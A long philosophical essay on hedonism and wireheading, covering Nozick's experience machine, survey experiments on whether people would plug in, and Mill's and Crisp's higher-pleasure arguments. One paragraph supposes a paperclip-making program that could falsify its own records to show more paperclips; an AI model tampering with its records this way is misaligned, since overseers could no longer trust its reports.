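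Hedonists can answer by imagining a universe that contains only rocks. Nobody there ever feels anything, and it is hard to see why anything in it would matter. Perhaps, then, feeling is what gives everything else its value. But feeling could be necessary for value without being sufficient, just as fire needs fuel as well as oxygen. Friendship, for example, might matter only among beings who can feel and still be worth more than the pleasure it brings.

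Hedonists can argue for wireheaded pleasure by comparing it with suffering. A machine that produced nothing but unbearable agony would be dreadful even if its victims had no plans to frustrate, no friends to lose and no understanding of what was happening to them. A theory of well-being that couldn't explain this would be badly incomplete. If pure agony can make a life terrible, pure bliss should be able to make one wonderful, unless pleasure and pain differ in some important way. They might, so this isn't a proof. But someone who thinks the agony machine is terrible and a machine that produces only bliss is worthless should be able to say what the difference is.

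### Must a benefit be felt?

Bramble finds most arguments for hedonism unconvincing and relies instead on what he calls the experience requirement, which is that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. For people who don't already find this obvious, he argues that if fame or success could benefit someone without affecting her experience, it could also benefit her after she died, which he thinks is impossible. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson were lonely and ill, and despaired because hardly anyone valued their work. Both became enormously famous after their deaths. Bramble argues that if this fame had been good for them, we should say that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, and we don't say that.

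Bramble concedes that posthumous fame might be a very small benefit, too small to redeem an unhappy life, though he can't see why such benefits should always be small. A bigger problem is that one could accept that nothing benefits the dead but explain it differently. According to one version of desire theory, satisfying a desire benefits a person only while she still has it. Van Gogh was dead when recognition came, so he no longer wanted it. But a living painter who wants recognition, and has it without knowing, would benefit on this theory even though her experience is unchanged.

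If the requirement is true, it rules out a mixed theory on which well-being takes two things, say pleasure and real fame. Bramble imagines a woman who has both and then loses the fame without finding out. The mixed theory implies that she is worse off although nothing in her experience has changed, which the requirement doesn't allow. The requirement would also rule out any theory on which a wireheader is worse off merely because her pleasure has the wrong cause.

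Bramble assumes the last step, from "only experience matters" to "only pleasure and pain matter". One could reject it and hold that a life with experiences of wonder or understanding is better than an equally pleasant life without them. Someone with this view would object to a wire that produced only a warm glow, but not to one that produced wonder.

His own version of hedonism also gives little support to wireheading with a simple electrode. He thinks that repeating exactly the same pleasure adds nothing to a lifetime's well-being. He also thinks that the greatest pleasures are those of love, learning and art, although an orgasm is much easier to notice. We tend to underestimate the pleasure of a friendship because it builds slowly, spreads through all of one's experience and depends on attending to the friend. If he is right, the best wireheading would feel more like an absorbing conversation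 with somebody one loves than an endless orgasm.

### Better designs

In 2005 the Dalai Lama told a congress of neuroscientists that he would be the first patient for a safe electrode that removed negative emotions, as long as it didn't impair his intelligence or critical mind. His remark appears at the top of Pearce's essay on wireheading on HedWeb. An electrode that leads to compulsion and self-neglect fails this condition, but Pearce's proposal to raise the hedonic set-point would meet it if it works as planned.

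HedWeb (2026) compares life under this scheme to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. Such a person's worst mood could be better than the best anyone feels now. Jo Cameron, one of a few people who already live with unusually little distress, has genetic mutations that leave her without pain or anxiety, and she thought her mood was normal. Pearce suggests that changing a dozen or so genes could make unpleasant experience trivial, though he grants that many genes influence mood and that changing one can have several effects. Cameron's case shows that a person can live without much suffering, which supports the modest part of his proposal, but it is not evidence for permanent bliss beyond anything people feel today.

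The other common image of engineered happiness comes from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers keep people docile with a pleasant drug called soma. Pearce thinks happiness needn't make anyone passive. Drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals explore more, and MDMA (ecstasy) can make people more loving for a few hours. These effects suggest that good feelings can go together with curiosity and kindness. But the effects are brief, and a drug that increases the urge to explore may be acting on wanting rather than pleasure.

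Pearce thinks that changing people's surroundings can't make them lastingly happier. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* connects his view with a crisis in John Stuart Mill's youth, when Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. Pearce thinks Mill's instinct was right, because people would drift back to their old level of happiness even in a Garden of Eden. He believes that a classical utilitarian must therefore accept the re-engineering of mood.

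A classical utilitarian may want to go further than Pearce does. On the invented scale used earlier, mood under his scheme moves between +5 and +15. If it averages +10, someone fixed at +15 would have 50% more pleasure. On this view, the dips are worth keeping only because they help people notice when something is wrong. HedWeb discusses using AI systems without feelings to detect problems instead, so that people could enjoy uniform bliss, and calls this a more radical option than the one Pearce explores. A total hedonistic utilitarian would support Pearce's gradients only until uniform bliss became safe and affordable.

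Gómez-Emilsson wants to keep people active and sociable by varying the kind of bliss they feel. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which is thrilling, from slow euphoria, which is calm, and spiritual euphoria, which comes with a changed sense of the big picture. Drug users who seek one of them develop tolerance, and feel worse than before when the drug wears off. Even if engineers removed both effects, a person might become absorbed in a single pleasure, as people on methamphetamine sometimes repeat one task for tens of hours.

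His solution is to rewire the brain so that each euphoria weakens itself and makes the next one easier to reach. He imagines a couple, Leona and Link, who wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in strange and creative states, and sink into deep relaxation at night. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in their current state. He also lists traits that wireheads would need to survive. They should always feel better than neutral, yet have an accurate picture of the world and of other people. They should be free to explore different states of consciousness, able to break out of mental loops, and protected against mind control. They should also produce useful information and find new ways to make others happy.

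The last two matter because he expects competition from what he calls pure replicators, intelligences that put everything into surviving and reproducing and don't care whether they or anyone else suffers. His wireheads are supposed to earn their living by discovering valuable new states of consciousness and selling the knowledge. This works only if enough buyers care how they feel, and pure replicators would not. The brain design is just as speculative. He supports it with an analysis of the moods that users of a social network chose from a list of 176 words. People who felt "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in a good mood for longer than usual, but this doesn't show that anyone could build a permanent cycle of good moods.

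If designs like these worked, they would answer the objections about starvation, addiction, boredom and idleness, but not the objection about consent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives the example of dissidents being dragged "kicking and screaming into the pleasure chambers". Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences rather than make them happy, have a direct reason to leave the dissidents alone. A hedonist can point to the fear that force would cause, and Pearce himself insists on freedom of choice. But if the dissidents would soon be ecstatic, and nobody else would be frightened, a hedonist who wants to maximise pleasure has no reason left to object to forcing them.

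People may also object that some moods ought to be bad. A mother with Pearce's raised baseline might be at +6 at her child's funeral. She would know what she had lost and feel much worse than she did the day before, but she would still feel better than most people do today at a wedding. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) replies to the charge that engineered happiness isn't real by arguing that our present set-point is also genetic, that nobody chose it, and that natural selection fixed it regardless of our well-being. This is a good answer to people who think natural moods are better because they are natural, but not to those who think a mother's grief should hurt.

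### Whose goal is pleasure?

A person might favour wireheading because she thinks that only feelings matter. If she gets something she wanted and feels nothing, she concludes that she was wrong to want it. As far as she can tell, everything she does is an attempt to feel good or to avoid feeling bad. When others say that they value truth or achievement for its own sake, she suspects that they have mistaken the pleasant feeling they get from thinking about these things for something deeper. Every reason they give her to refuse wireheading seems to assume that something besides feeling matters.

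Her opponent answers that a goal can be about the world rather than about a feeling. A computer program whose only goal is to make paperclips could alter its own records to show an astronomical number of them. But it chooses between options by predicting how many paperclips each would produce, and it predicts that altering the records would produce none, so it goes on making paperclips. For the same reason, a doctor who wants to cure malaria can turn down a device that would make her feel she had succeeded. Refusing the wire can therefore be consistent. But since the argument works equally well for paperclips, it can't show that the doctor's goal is better than the wireheader's.

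The first woman may say that pleasure is the default, the goal that remains when nobody can justify any other. Her opponent can ask why. People who lose faith in their old goals take up many different new ones, and judging the world by the feelings it contains is itself a value that needs a defence. Letting him try the wire wouldn't settle the matter. He might well be delighted with it afterwards, but the wire could make him delighted with anything, so his delight would be poor evidence of whether he had been right to refuse it.

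Suppose a woman favours wireheading and a man opposes it. If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, at least one of them is mistaken. Rawlette and Sinhababu try to show that the man is, by identifying a value in pleasure that he ought to recognise whatever he wants. If there are no such truths, she can choose wireheading and he can decline it, and neither need be wrong. That would be acceptable as long as each is choosing only for themselves, but it would not help them decide what to do with an empty galaxy that she would like to fill with bliss and he would like to use for something else.

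## What does refusing the experience machine show?

The best-known attempt to show that something besides feeling matters is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Scientists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you would believe they were happening. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and expected his readers to say no.

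Nozick gave three reasons for refusing, which are listed in the online reading notes *Experience machine*. First, we want to do things, and the machine gives us only the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person. A man in a tank who experiences rescuing a child from a fire isn't brave, and Nozick thought he wasn't kind, clever or anything else either. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, we want contact with a deeper reality than one that people have made. *Robert Nozick's Experience Machine*, a philosophy forum post (Wheatley, 2020), quotes his remark that the machine can simulate the experience of such contact but can't provide the contact itself. Someone who had spent her life looking for God could experience finding him, but only as the programmers imagined it.

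Nozick then imagined other machines to address these reasons. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, so you could become brave before you entered the tank. A result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He thought people would still be reluctant to use them, because all these machines disturb us by living our lives for us. If a result machine cured malaria on a doctor's behalf, for example, she would not have cured it herself.

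In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick retold the story and closed some loopholes. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now supply the machines, and everybody can have one, so you needn't stay out to help others. The user now plugs in for the rest of her life, instead of coming out every two years to choose her next experiences as in the 1974 version. Nozick also wanted readers to compare the machine with an ordinary life rather than a life of torture, which almost anyone would leave.

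If hedonism about well-being is true, all that matters about your life is how it feels from the inside, so a lifetime in the machine should be at least as good as any other you could have. The same goes for any other theory on which only experiences matter. Someone who thinks wonder is good for us as well as pleasure, for example, has the same difficulty, because the machine can supply wonder too.

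### From refusing to a claim about well-being

People who appeal to the machine often run two arguments together. The first infers that contact with reality is good for us from the fact that most of us would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, by Lorenzo Buscicchi, rejects this as invalid, because what people value may differ from what they ought to value. Most people value wealth, but someone who is indifferent to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. A hedonist can also object that the argument assumes getting what we want is good for us, which she denies.

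Bramble (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine* that Nozick did not argue in this way. Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. On Bramble's reading, Nozick's question about what you would choose is meant only to prompt the judgement that plugging in would not be best for you. Hedonism implies that it would be best, so if the judgement is right, hedonism is false. Nozick offers no argument for the judgement but relies on his readers to share it, as some hedonists do, including Bramble.

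If you would refuse the experience machine because you are afraid of electrodes, or because religious fanatics might storm the building while you floated helplessly inside, your refusal would be no evidence against hedonism. But Nozick could ask you to set aside your own choice and imagine a stranger whose machine never fails and whom nobody disturbs. If you still think the stranger could have had a better life outside, those fears probably aren't the reason.

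A judgement can be widely shared and still be wrong, so the argument needs a further step. According to the Encyclopedia, the argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them in itself. This inference fails if something else explains the judgement just as well. Since about 2010, philosophers have used surveys to test for other explanations.

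Bramble adds that desire theories also have trouble with the machine. A desire theorist can say that plugging in would be bad for most of us, because most of us want real friends and achievements. But a few people say they would be happy to plug in, and desire theories imply that the machine would be best for them. It seems to Bramble that these people would be missing something too. Anyone who agrees can't explain what is wrong with the machine by pointing to what its user wants.

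### How many people refuse?

The philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 students of marketing and philosophy, and 84% were against plugging in. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a much shorter version, which 71% refused. Nozick was right that most people say no, though the minority who say yes is larger than philosophers used to assume.

Weijers also asked for reasons, and some of them had little to do with the value of reality. About 34% of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a good hedonist reason to refuse. A further 10% called the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers attributed to overactive imagination. The Encyclopedia objects that this is unfair, since the machine's artificiality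 was one of Nozick's own objections to it.

These mistakes can't explain the whole result. Roughly 66 of the 79 students refused and 13 accepted. If we exclude every refusal in all three groups, and assume nobody belonged to more than one, about 31 refusals are left. That is still more than twice the number who accepted, and some of the 13 may have misread the story too.

Moral concerns are harder to remove from the thought experiment. Some of Weijers's students wrote that they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. Guido Löhr found that trained philosophers did no better. One said that he or she couldn't ignore "my husband and son", and another that a girlfriend would be sad. Among the people who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others failed to imagine the case as described. Even a hedonistic utilitarian might refuse for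 moral reasons, because if she stayed out she might persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives contain more pleasure than one. All of these people could refuse without thinking that the machine would be bad for them.

### Waking up in the machine

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things are now. People with this bias keep their old car, or vote for the politician already in office, when they would not have picked either from scratch. It could explain why people refuse the machine, since plugging in means giving up the only life they know. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would *leave* a machine they were already in. If they care about reality, they should want to get out, and if they are just attached to what they have, they should want to stay.

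Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, ran a test of this kind with three groups of 24 students. He asked each student to imagine learning that her whole life so far had taken place in a machine. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces part of his wording, in which the people in charge apologise and explain that they had meant to connect somebody else. She can return to her real life, or stay and have her memory of the conversation erased. De Brigard told one group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and another that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. He told the third group nothing about their real lives.

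De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told they would return to prison, 87% preferred to stay, as did half of those told they would return to a life of luxury in Monaco. The Encyclopedia reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure is for the prison group only. The prison result is unsurprising, since even someone who valued reality a great deal might stay to avoid jail. The Monaco result is much more interesting, because half of that group turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

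The result also comes from 24 people, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Weijers objected that the reversed case turns status quo bias round instead of removing it, because the machine is now the familiar option and the bias favours staying in it. If people want to stay in reality when they think they are in reality, and in the machine when they think they are in the machine, then familiarity affects at least one of the answers. The comparison doesn't tell us what an unbiased person would choose.

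Attachment to other people may matter as much as familiarity. The blog post argues that De Brigard's version removes the worry about abandoning one's family, but a woman who has spent her whole life in the machine would lose all her relationships by unplugging. The philosopher Basil Smith drew attention to losses of this kind in 2011. Wanting to keep the people you love isn't an irrational bias, even if you have just found out that they are simulations.

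### Boris and the missing friends

Weijers tried to design a version in which neither option was the status quo. Participants read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and to say what would be best for Boris. Of the 82 participants, 54.5% chose the machine.

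That is 40 percentage points higher than the 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke down the increase. Removing irrelevant details from the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the two lives added another 12. People may be more detached about a stranger's life than about their own, so asking about a stranger may also have weakened status quo bias. Even if it did, the bias accounts for at most 24 of the 40 points.

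The same talk reports two newer surveys. In the first, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them a far more enjoyable life, free of illness and disability, with improved versions of their favourite people. 42% said they should accept. In the second, he asked 101 other people the same question but added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in touch again, and 68% said they should accept.

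Weijers takes this to show that people value reality less once their family has left it. He is probably right, but the result helps hedonism less than it seems to. In the first survey, participants could stay out and keep their real friends, or go in and have copies who were better company. A hedonist should prefer the copies. The difference between the surveys suggests that about a quarter of people think real friends are better for them than copies, even though the copies would give them more pleasure. Another 32% would stay out even with no friends or family left outside.

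Weijers also found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept the machine. He warned that some of these links may be due to chance, because he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. The link with depression makes sense on almost any theory, since people whose lives feel bad have more to gain.

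### What if both lives feel the same?

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) argues that Weijers's result doesn't support hedonism. Boris would be far happier in the machine, so somebody who believes that reality is good for people could still choose it for him if she thinks the extra pleasure is worth more. Suppose that the rest of Boris's life would contain 100 units of pleasure in the machine and 50 outside, and that being in touch with reality is worth 20 units. Life in the machine would then be worth 100 and life outside 70. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and thinks that many people hold it.

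Rowland finds some support for this in De Brigard's figures, because more people left the machine for Monaco than for prison. That is weak evidence, because a hedonist would also be more willing to leave for Monaco, where she would expect to enjoy herself.

A better test makes the two lives equally pleasant. Rowland recruited 81 people online and gave them a new version of the story, in which Boris will be exactly as happy in reality as in the machine, and the machine is certain not to fail. This time 73 of the 81, or just over 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

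Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Buscicchi considers this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. If participants had thought the lives equal, they should also have split about evenly between the two boxes, and they clearly didn't.

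Buscicchi has a second objection, which he develops in his thesis, *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021). He calls it the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that hedonism is true, but thinks that if it is false, reality is worth 20 units. Choosing the real life gives her an expected gain of

$$0.05 \times 20 = 1$$

unit, and it costs her nothing, because the pleasure is the same either way. She should therefore choose reality even though she is almost certain that it has no value. On this view, Nozick's original case was the better test, because people had to give up pleasure to stay in touch with reality.

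Rowland's survey shows that very few people are confident that reality is worth nothing, though Buscicchi is right that it can't show how *much* people value it. Some people also don't judge the real life better when they think about the case in which both lives feel the same. Bramble agrees with Nozick that it wouldn't be best for someone to plug in halfway through her life, but he finds it much more intuitive that two people whose lives have felt exactly the same from birth to death are equally well off. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that those who prefer the real life are influenced by morality, since only the person in the real world does anything for others. Rowland told participants to ignore this, but Nozick gave his readers the same instruction, and some still worried about their families.

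### Values or calculations?

Chad Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, thinks that both sides have misunderstood what people are doing when they accept or refuse the machine. In his view, people are weighing what they would gain against what they would have to give up, not reporting an intuition about what is good for us. This would explain why the answers vary so much. A happily married woman and a man in constant pain might agree completely about what makes a life good, and still answer differently because they would be giving up different things.

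Stevenson's account fits Weijers's two surveys well. Hearing that your friends have left for good changes what you would lose by plugging in, but not your values. If Stevenson is right, we can't assume that the 54.5% who chose the machine for Boris are hedonists, or that everyone who refuses it does so because they value reality. A calculation can still reveal what someone values, though. A person who knowingly gives up pleasure for something else must think that other thing is worth having. If she has followed the instructions and is thinking only of her own good, she isn't reasoning as a hedonist would.

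He also points out that these experiments forced people to choose between the machine and reality. Participants couldn't say that they didn't know, that the choice was difficult, or that they were unsure of their answer. If most of the people who chose the machine for Boris nearly chose reality, then the 54.5% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Red or Blue Pill?*, the economists Arrieta and Bolte (2023) studied the question without a machine. Economists usually infer welfare from the preferences people reveal in their choices, but this works only where people find out whether they got what they wanted. Arrieta and Bolte therefore had participants choose on behalf of another person, Alex, knowing what he preferred and whether he expected to get it. Alex would learn the outcome in some cases but never in others. Suppose, to take an invented example, that Alex wants a letter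 he has written to reach an old friend, and you can send it knowing that he will never hear whether it arrived. If only his beliefs matter to his welfare, there is no point in sending it for his sake.

Arrieta Zefferino reports in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% thought both his beliefs and the truth mattered. So about 71% gave some weight to what was true. This is probably the best evidence that people think well-being goes beyond experience, because participants don't have to picture a tank or imagine abandoning a familiar life.

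The result still isn't conclusive. Participants may have respected Alex's wishes because it seemed decent, not because they thought he would be better off. The two economists assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves. A desire theorist would also recommend giving Alex what he wants, so the result doesn't show that contact with reality is good for people who don't care about it.

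### What is left of the argument

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes refusals to status quo bias, and also to risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble. He adds the example of Second Life, an online world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. The example shows that a virtual life can have considerable value, but Second Life isn't much like Nozick's machine, because its users know that they are in a virtual world, can leave whenever they like, and meet other real people there.

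The philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a machine in which everyone shares a single virtual world, where they can make friends, take decisions and understand things. A virtual Kilimanjaro would take as much planning and skill to climb as the real one, and would be as independent of the climber's wishes. Crisp concludes that the difference between real and virtual may not matter to well-being at all. He thinks Nozick's machine has distracted people from the much older question of whether anything besides pleasure is good for us. His shared world removes much of what people dislike about Nozick's machine, including the loneliness. But someone who values real friendship can accept everything he says about it and still reject hedonism, because under hedonism a real friend counts for no more than a convincing imitation.

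Hedonists can also try to explain away the judgement. Crisp has suggested elsewhere that evolution favoured people who cared about honesty and accomplishment, since they were harder to deceive and earned a larger share of the food. Matthew Silverstein argues that we come to want contact with reality because people who want it tend to be happier. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, writing as Sharon Hewitt, argues more modestly that we can't tell where our immediate judgements come from, so they may not track what is good in itself.

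Bramble has doubts about such explanations, although they would help his side. If we came to want real achievements because wanting them was useful, he asks, how does that make us think they are good for people in general? He also asks which judgements about well-being would survive the same kind of explanation. The belief that pleasure is good might not, as with Sinhababu's argument from evolution. Bramble adds that he doesn't particularly value authenticity or accomplishment, yet still finds it obvious that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone.

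Weijers once listed 28 scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism. The evidence no longer supports that claim, since the share of people who accept the machine ranges from 16% to 68% depending on the wording. It is still fairly common to judge that some things are good for us whether or not they affect how we feel, and that enough pleasure can outweigh them. If that judgement is right, hedonism about well-being is false. The judgement may be wrong, but hedonists have to give a reason to think so, and status quo bias explains only part of why people make it.

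### The machine and the wire

Nozick's machine gives its user much more than pleasure. She has the experience of writing books, falling in love and getting over disappointments, and every day is different. The simplest kind of wireheading gives only pleasure, so a person could accept either one and refuse the other.

Someone who dislikes the machine because it deceives people may not have the same objection to wireheading. The user of the machine is wrong about almost everything in her life, but a wireheader can know that she is sitting in a chair with the current on. Fred Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism on which a pleasure is worth more if the person takes it in something true. This lowers the value of a life in the machine, where people take pleasure in successes they never had. Its implications for the wireheader are less clear, because her pleasure may not be about anything.

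Hindriks and Douven tested something closer to wireheading. They replaced the machine with an "experience pill" in one version and with a pill that improves a person's general functioning in another. Participants were more willing to take the experience pill (53%) than to enter the machine (29%). The Encyclopedia compares the experience pill to amphetamines or cocaine, because it changes how people feel but not what they perceive. It concludes that the pill tests whether our feelings should be appropriate to our situation, which is a different question from Nozick's. That difference makes the pill a better test for wireheading, because a person on it still has her job and her friends, much as she would if her hedonic set-point were raised, as David Pearce proposes.

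People who would accept the experience machine may still refuse wireheading. Weijers told participants that life in the machine would include striving for goals and feeling grief, and those who chose it for Boris may have thought these experiences would be good for him. Anyone who thinks experiences of wonder or understanding are good in themselves also has a reason to prefer the machine to a constant high.

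In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis asked participants to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that produces a steady, heroin-like pleasure with no virtual world. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis concluded that hedonism about well-being fails, but her question was about the future of the whole world, which people can reject without denying that everyone in it is well off. The mention of heroin may also have put people off, and some may have imagined that the users would be bored, although the description ruled this out.

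The figure is far lower than any for Nozick's machine, so people may care a good deal about the varied life the machine seems to offer. But Inglis changed too many things at once for her result to show this. A better test would describe one person choosing between a varied life in the machine and a constant high with the same amount of pleasure, and let participants answer that the two are equally good for her, as a hedonist must.

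## What could be missing from a life of constant pleasure?

The experience machine gives its user a varied life along with the pleasure. Philosophers have also imagined a life with nothing but pleasure and asked whether anyone would want it. Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) contains an early example. Socrates questions Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, and they agree that the good must be sufficient, so that someone who has it needs nothing more. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and that he wouldn't need intelligence because with enjoyment he would have everything.

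Socrates then imagines Protarchus losing his mental abilities one by one. Without memory, Protarchus couldn't recall ever having enjoyed himself. Without true beliefs, he wouldn't think he was enjoying himself even while he was, and without the power to calculate, he couldn't look forward to enjoying himself later. Socrates says this would be the life of "a mollusc or some other shell-fish like the oyster", and Protarchus admits he is speechless. Socrates next describes a life of perfect knowledge with no pleasure or pain. Protarchus doesn't want that either, and thinks everyone would prefer a mixture of pleasure and knowledge. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor thought is the good, since neither is sufficient.

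A hedonist can reply that Protarchus gave in too quickly. A creature that can't think "I am enjoying this" may still enjoy it, as a baby presumably enjoys being fed. Memory and anticipation also give us much pleasure, so we may imagine a life without them as less pleasant, even though Socrates specified that it has the greatest pleasures. But if the mollusc's life and the mixed life contained equal pleasure, the hedonist would have to call them equally good, and few people would be indifferent between them.

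Socrates' other case, knowledge without pleasure, seems to favour hedonism. In a draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has every virtue, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life is worth anything to her. The things a wireheader lacks may therefore be worthless without pleasure. But this doesn't show that only pleasure matters, because the same reasoning applied to a life of pleasure without thought would show that only thought matters. Both cases fit better with Protarchus's final view that a good life needs both pleasure and thought.

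### Haydn and the oyster

The example of a soul in heaven choosing between a human life and an oyster's comes from Crisp's (1997) guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. In his version, the human is the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, succeed, travel, be good company and die at 77. The oyster's pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel in charge is keen to get rid of the oyster's life and will make it as long as the soul likes. The oyster will enjoy its ten millionth bask in the water as much as its first.

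Some utilitarians accept that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's. The full title of the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* includes the advice "Be An Eternal Oyster". Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, cites an earlier version of the comparison from 1927, in which the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared an oyster-like life with a million years of human life full of knowledge, virtue and love. McTaggart concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough.

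Kraut looks for McTaggart's mistake. One possibility is that an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so it has something good now and something good later, but its life as a whole doesn't keep getting better. If so, a happiness machine with no memory would be no better off running for a century than for a minute. But by the same reasoning, an animal with no idea of its own future would be no worse off suffering for a year than for a minute, which is very hard to believe. Someone who adds up the pleasure of different minds could also add up the pleasure of unconnected moments in the same way.

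Another possibility is that each further year of the same pleasure is worth less than the one before. Kraut prefers a third, that some goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. He compares this to judging a student who writes a few A papers to be better than one who writes many C papers. The comparison doesn't help much, because we judge students by something like their average, and McTaggart would deny that we should judge lives that way. Kraut thinks his view needs no explanation, since he knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and can judge that no amount of it would match the best human experiences. But he has experienced only the taste, and nobody has experienced thousands of years of anything.

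The oyster is also a poor comparison for a wireheader, because its pleasure is faint and a wireheader's might be much more intense than anything Haydn felt. Someone might reject the oyster's life because no moment of it is very good, and still think every moment of the wireheader's life is wonderful.

### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill was answering critics who thought hedonism fit only for swine, probably including the writer Thomas Carlyle, who had called utilitarianism a "pig philosophy". In the passages that Crisp quotes, Mill says we should find out which of two pleasures is higher in quality by asking people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more valuable. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is higher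 in quality. Mill concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

Giving Haydn's pleasures extra weight isn't enough to make his life better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. On the numbers used earlier, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes the human's after 80,000 years. If each unit of human pleasure counted a thousand times as much, that would take 80 million years, and the angel could offer that too. Mill needs the stronger claim that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could ever equal a pleasure such as Haydn's in conducting at his own degree ceremony in Oxford.

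Crisp notes a puzzle about this claim. If a series of pleasures ran by tiny steps from the oyster's to Haydn's, one of those steps would have to make an infinitely large difference to value, and it is hard to see why any of them would. Whether a pleasure is "higher" also depends on what it is compared with. Crisp would choose the taste of a good cappuccino over any amount of scratching an itch, but wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino.

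Critics commonly object that Mill has abandoned hedonism, because quality must be something beyond pleasantness. If he answers that Haydn's pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then enough of the oyster's pleasure should outweigh them. Crisp replies on Mill's behalf that these critics assume that how pleasant an experience is depends only on its length and intensity. Mill can say that its nobility also makes it more pleasant. If asked why, he can answer that this is simply how pleasure is, just as Bentham had no further reason why intensity matters. Crisp still sees a gap in Mill's account, because it is odd that nobility can add so much to the value of a pleasure but be worth nothing without pleasure.

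Crisp's 2003 draft defends a view close to Mill's with a more ordinary example. A woman compares drinking ice-cold lemonade with reading *Pride and Prejudice*, and says no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel. She mentions its wit, syntax and characters. A hedonist can accept all this, because her enjoyment is still what benefits her, and these qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much.

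In the draft, Crisp takes enjoyment to be an experience that a person desires because of how it feels. He therefore has the angel make a second offer, to alter your desires so that you want the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp says the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and agree that the oyster's life would then be better for you. In the published version of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) instead defends the view that enjoyable experiences share a special feeling. On that view, the angel would have to alter the feeling rather than the desire, but the hedonist would have to accept the same conclusion. The second offer is much closer to wireheading than the first, because someone who can install pleasure directly doesn't need to give people anything worth enjoying.

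We can't yet use Mill's test to decide whether wireheading is a lower pleasure. His judges must have experienced both kinds of pleasure being compared, and nobody has had both an ordinary life and years of constant pleasure from wireheading. Even if somebody had, wireheading might have changed her preferences, which would make her judgment doubtful.

### What the critics miss

Some critics think the wireheader lacks other *experiences*. Kraut imagines a three-year-old who enters the experience machine to eat chocolate cake without interruption. She comes out every two years and always chooses more cake, because she has never known anything better. She would be missing just as much if she ate real cake all day and never felt ill. Kraut believes that well-being consists entirely of experiences, but that pleasure is only one part of what makes them good. He says we would be deeply disappointed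 if someone could give us the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound.

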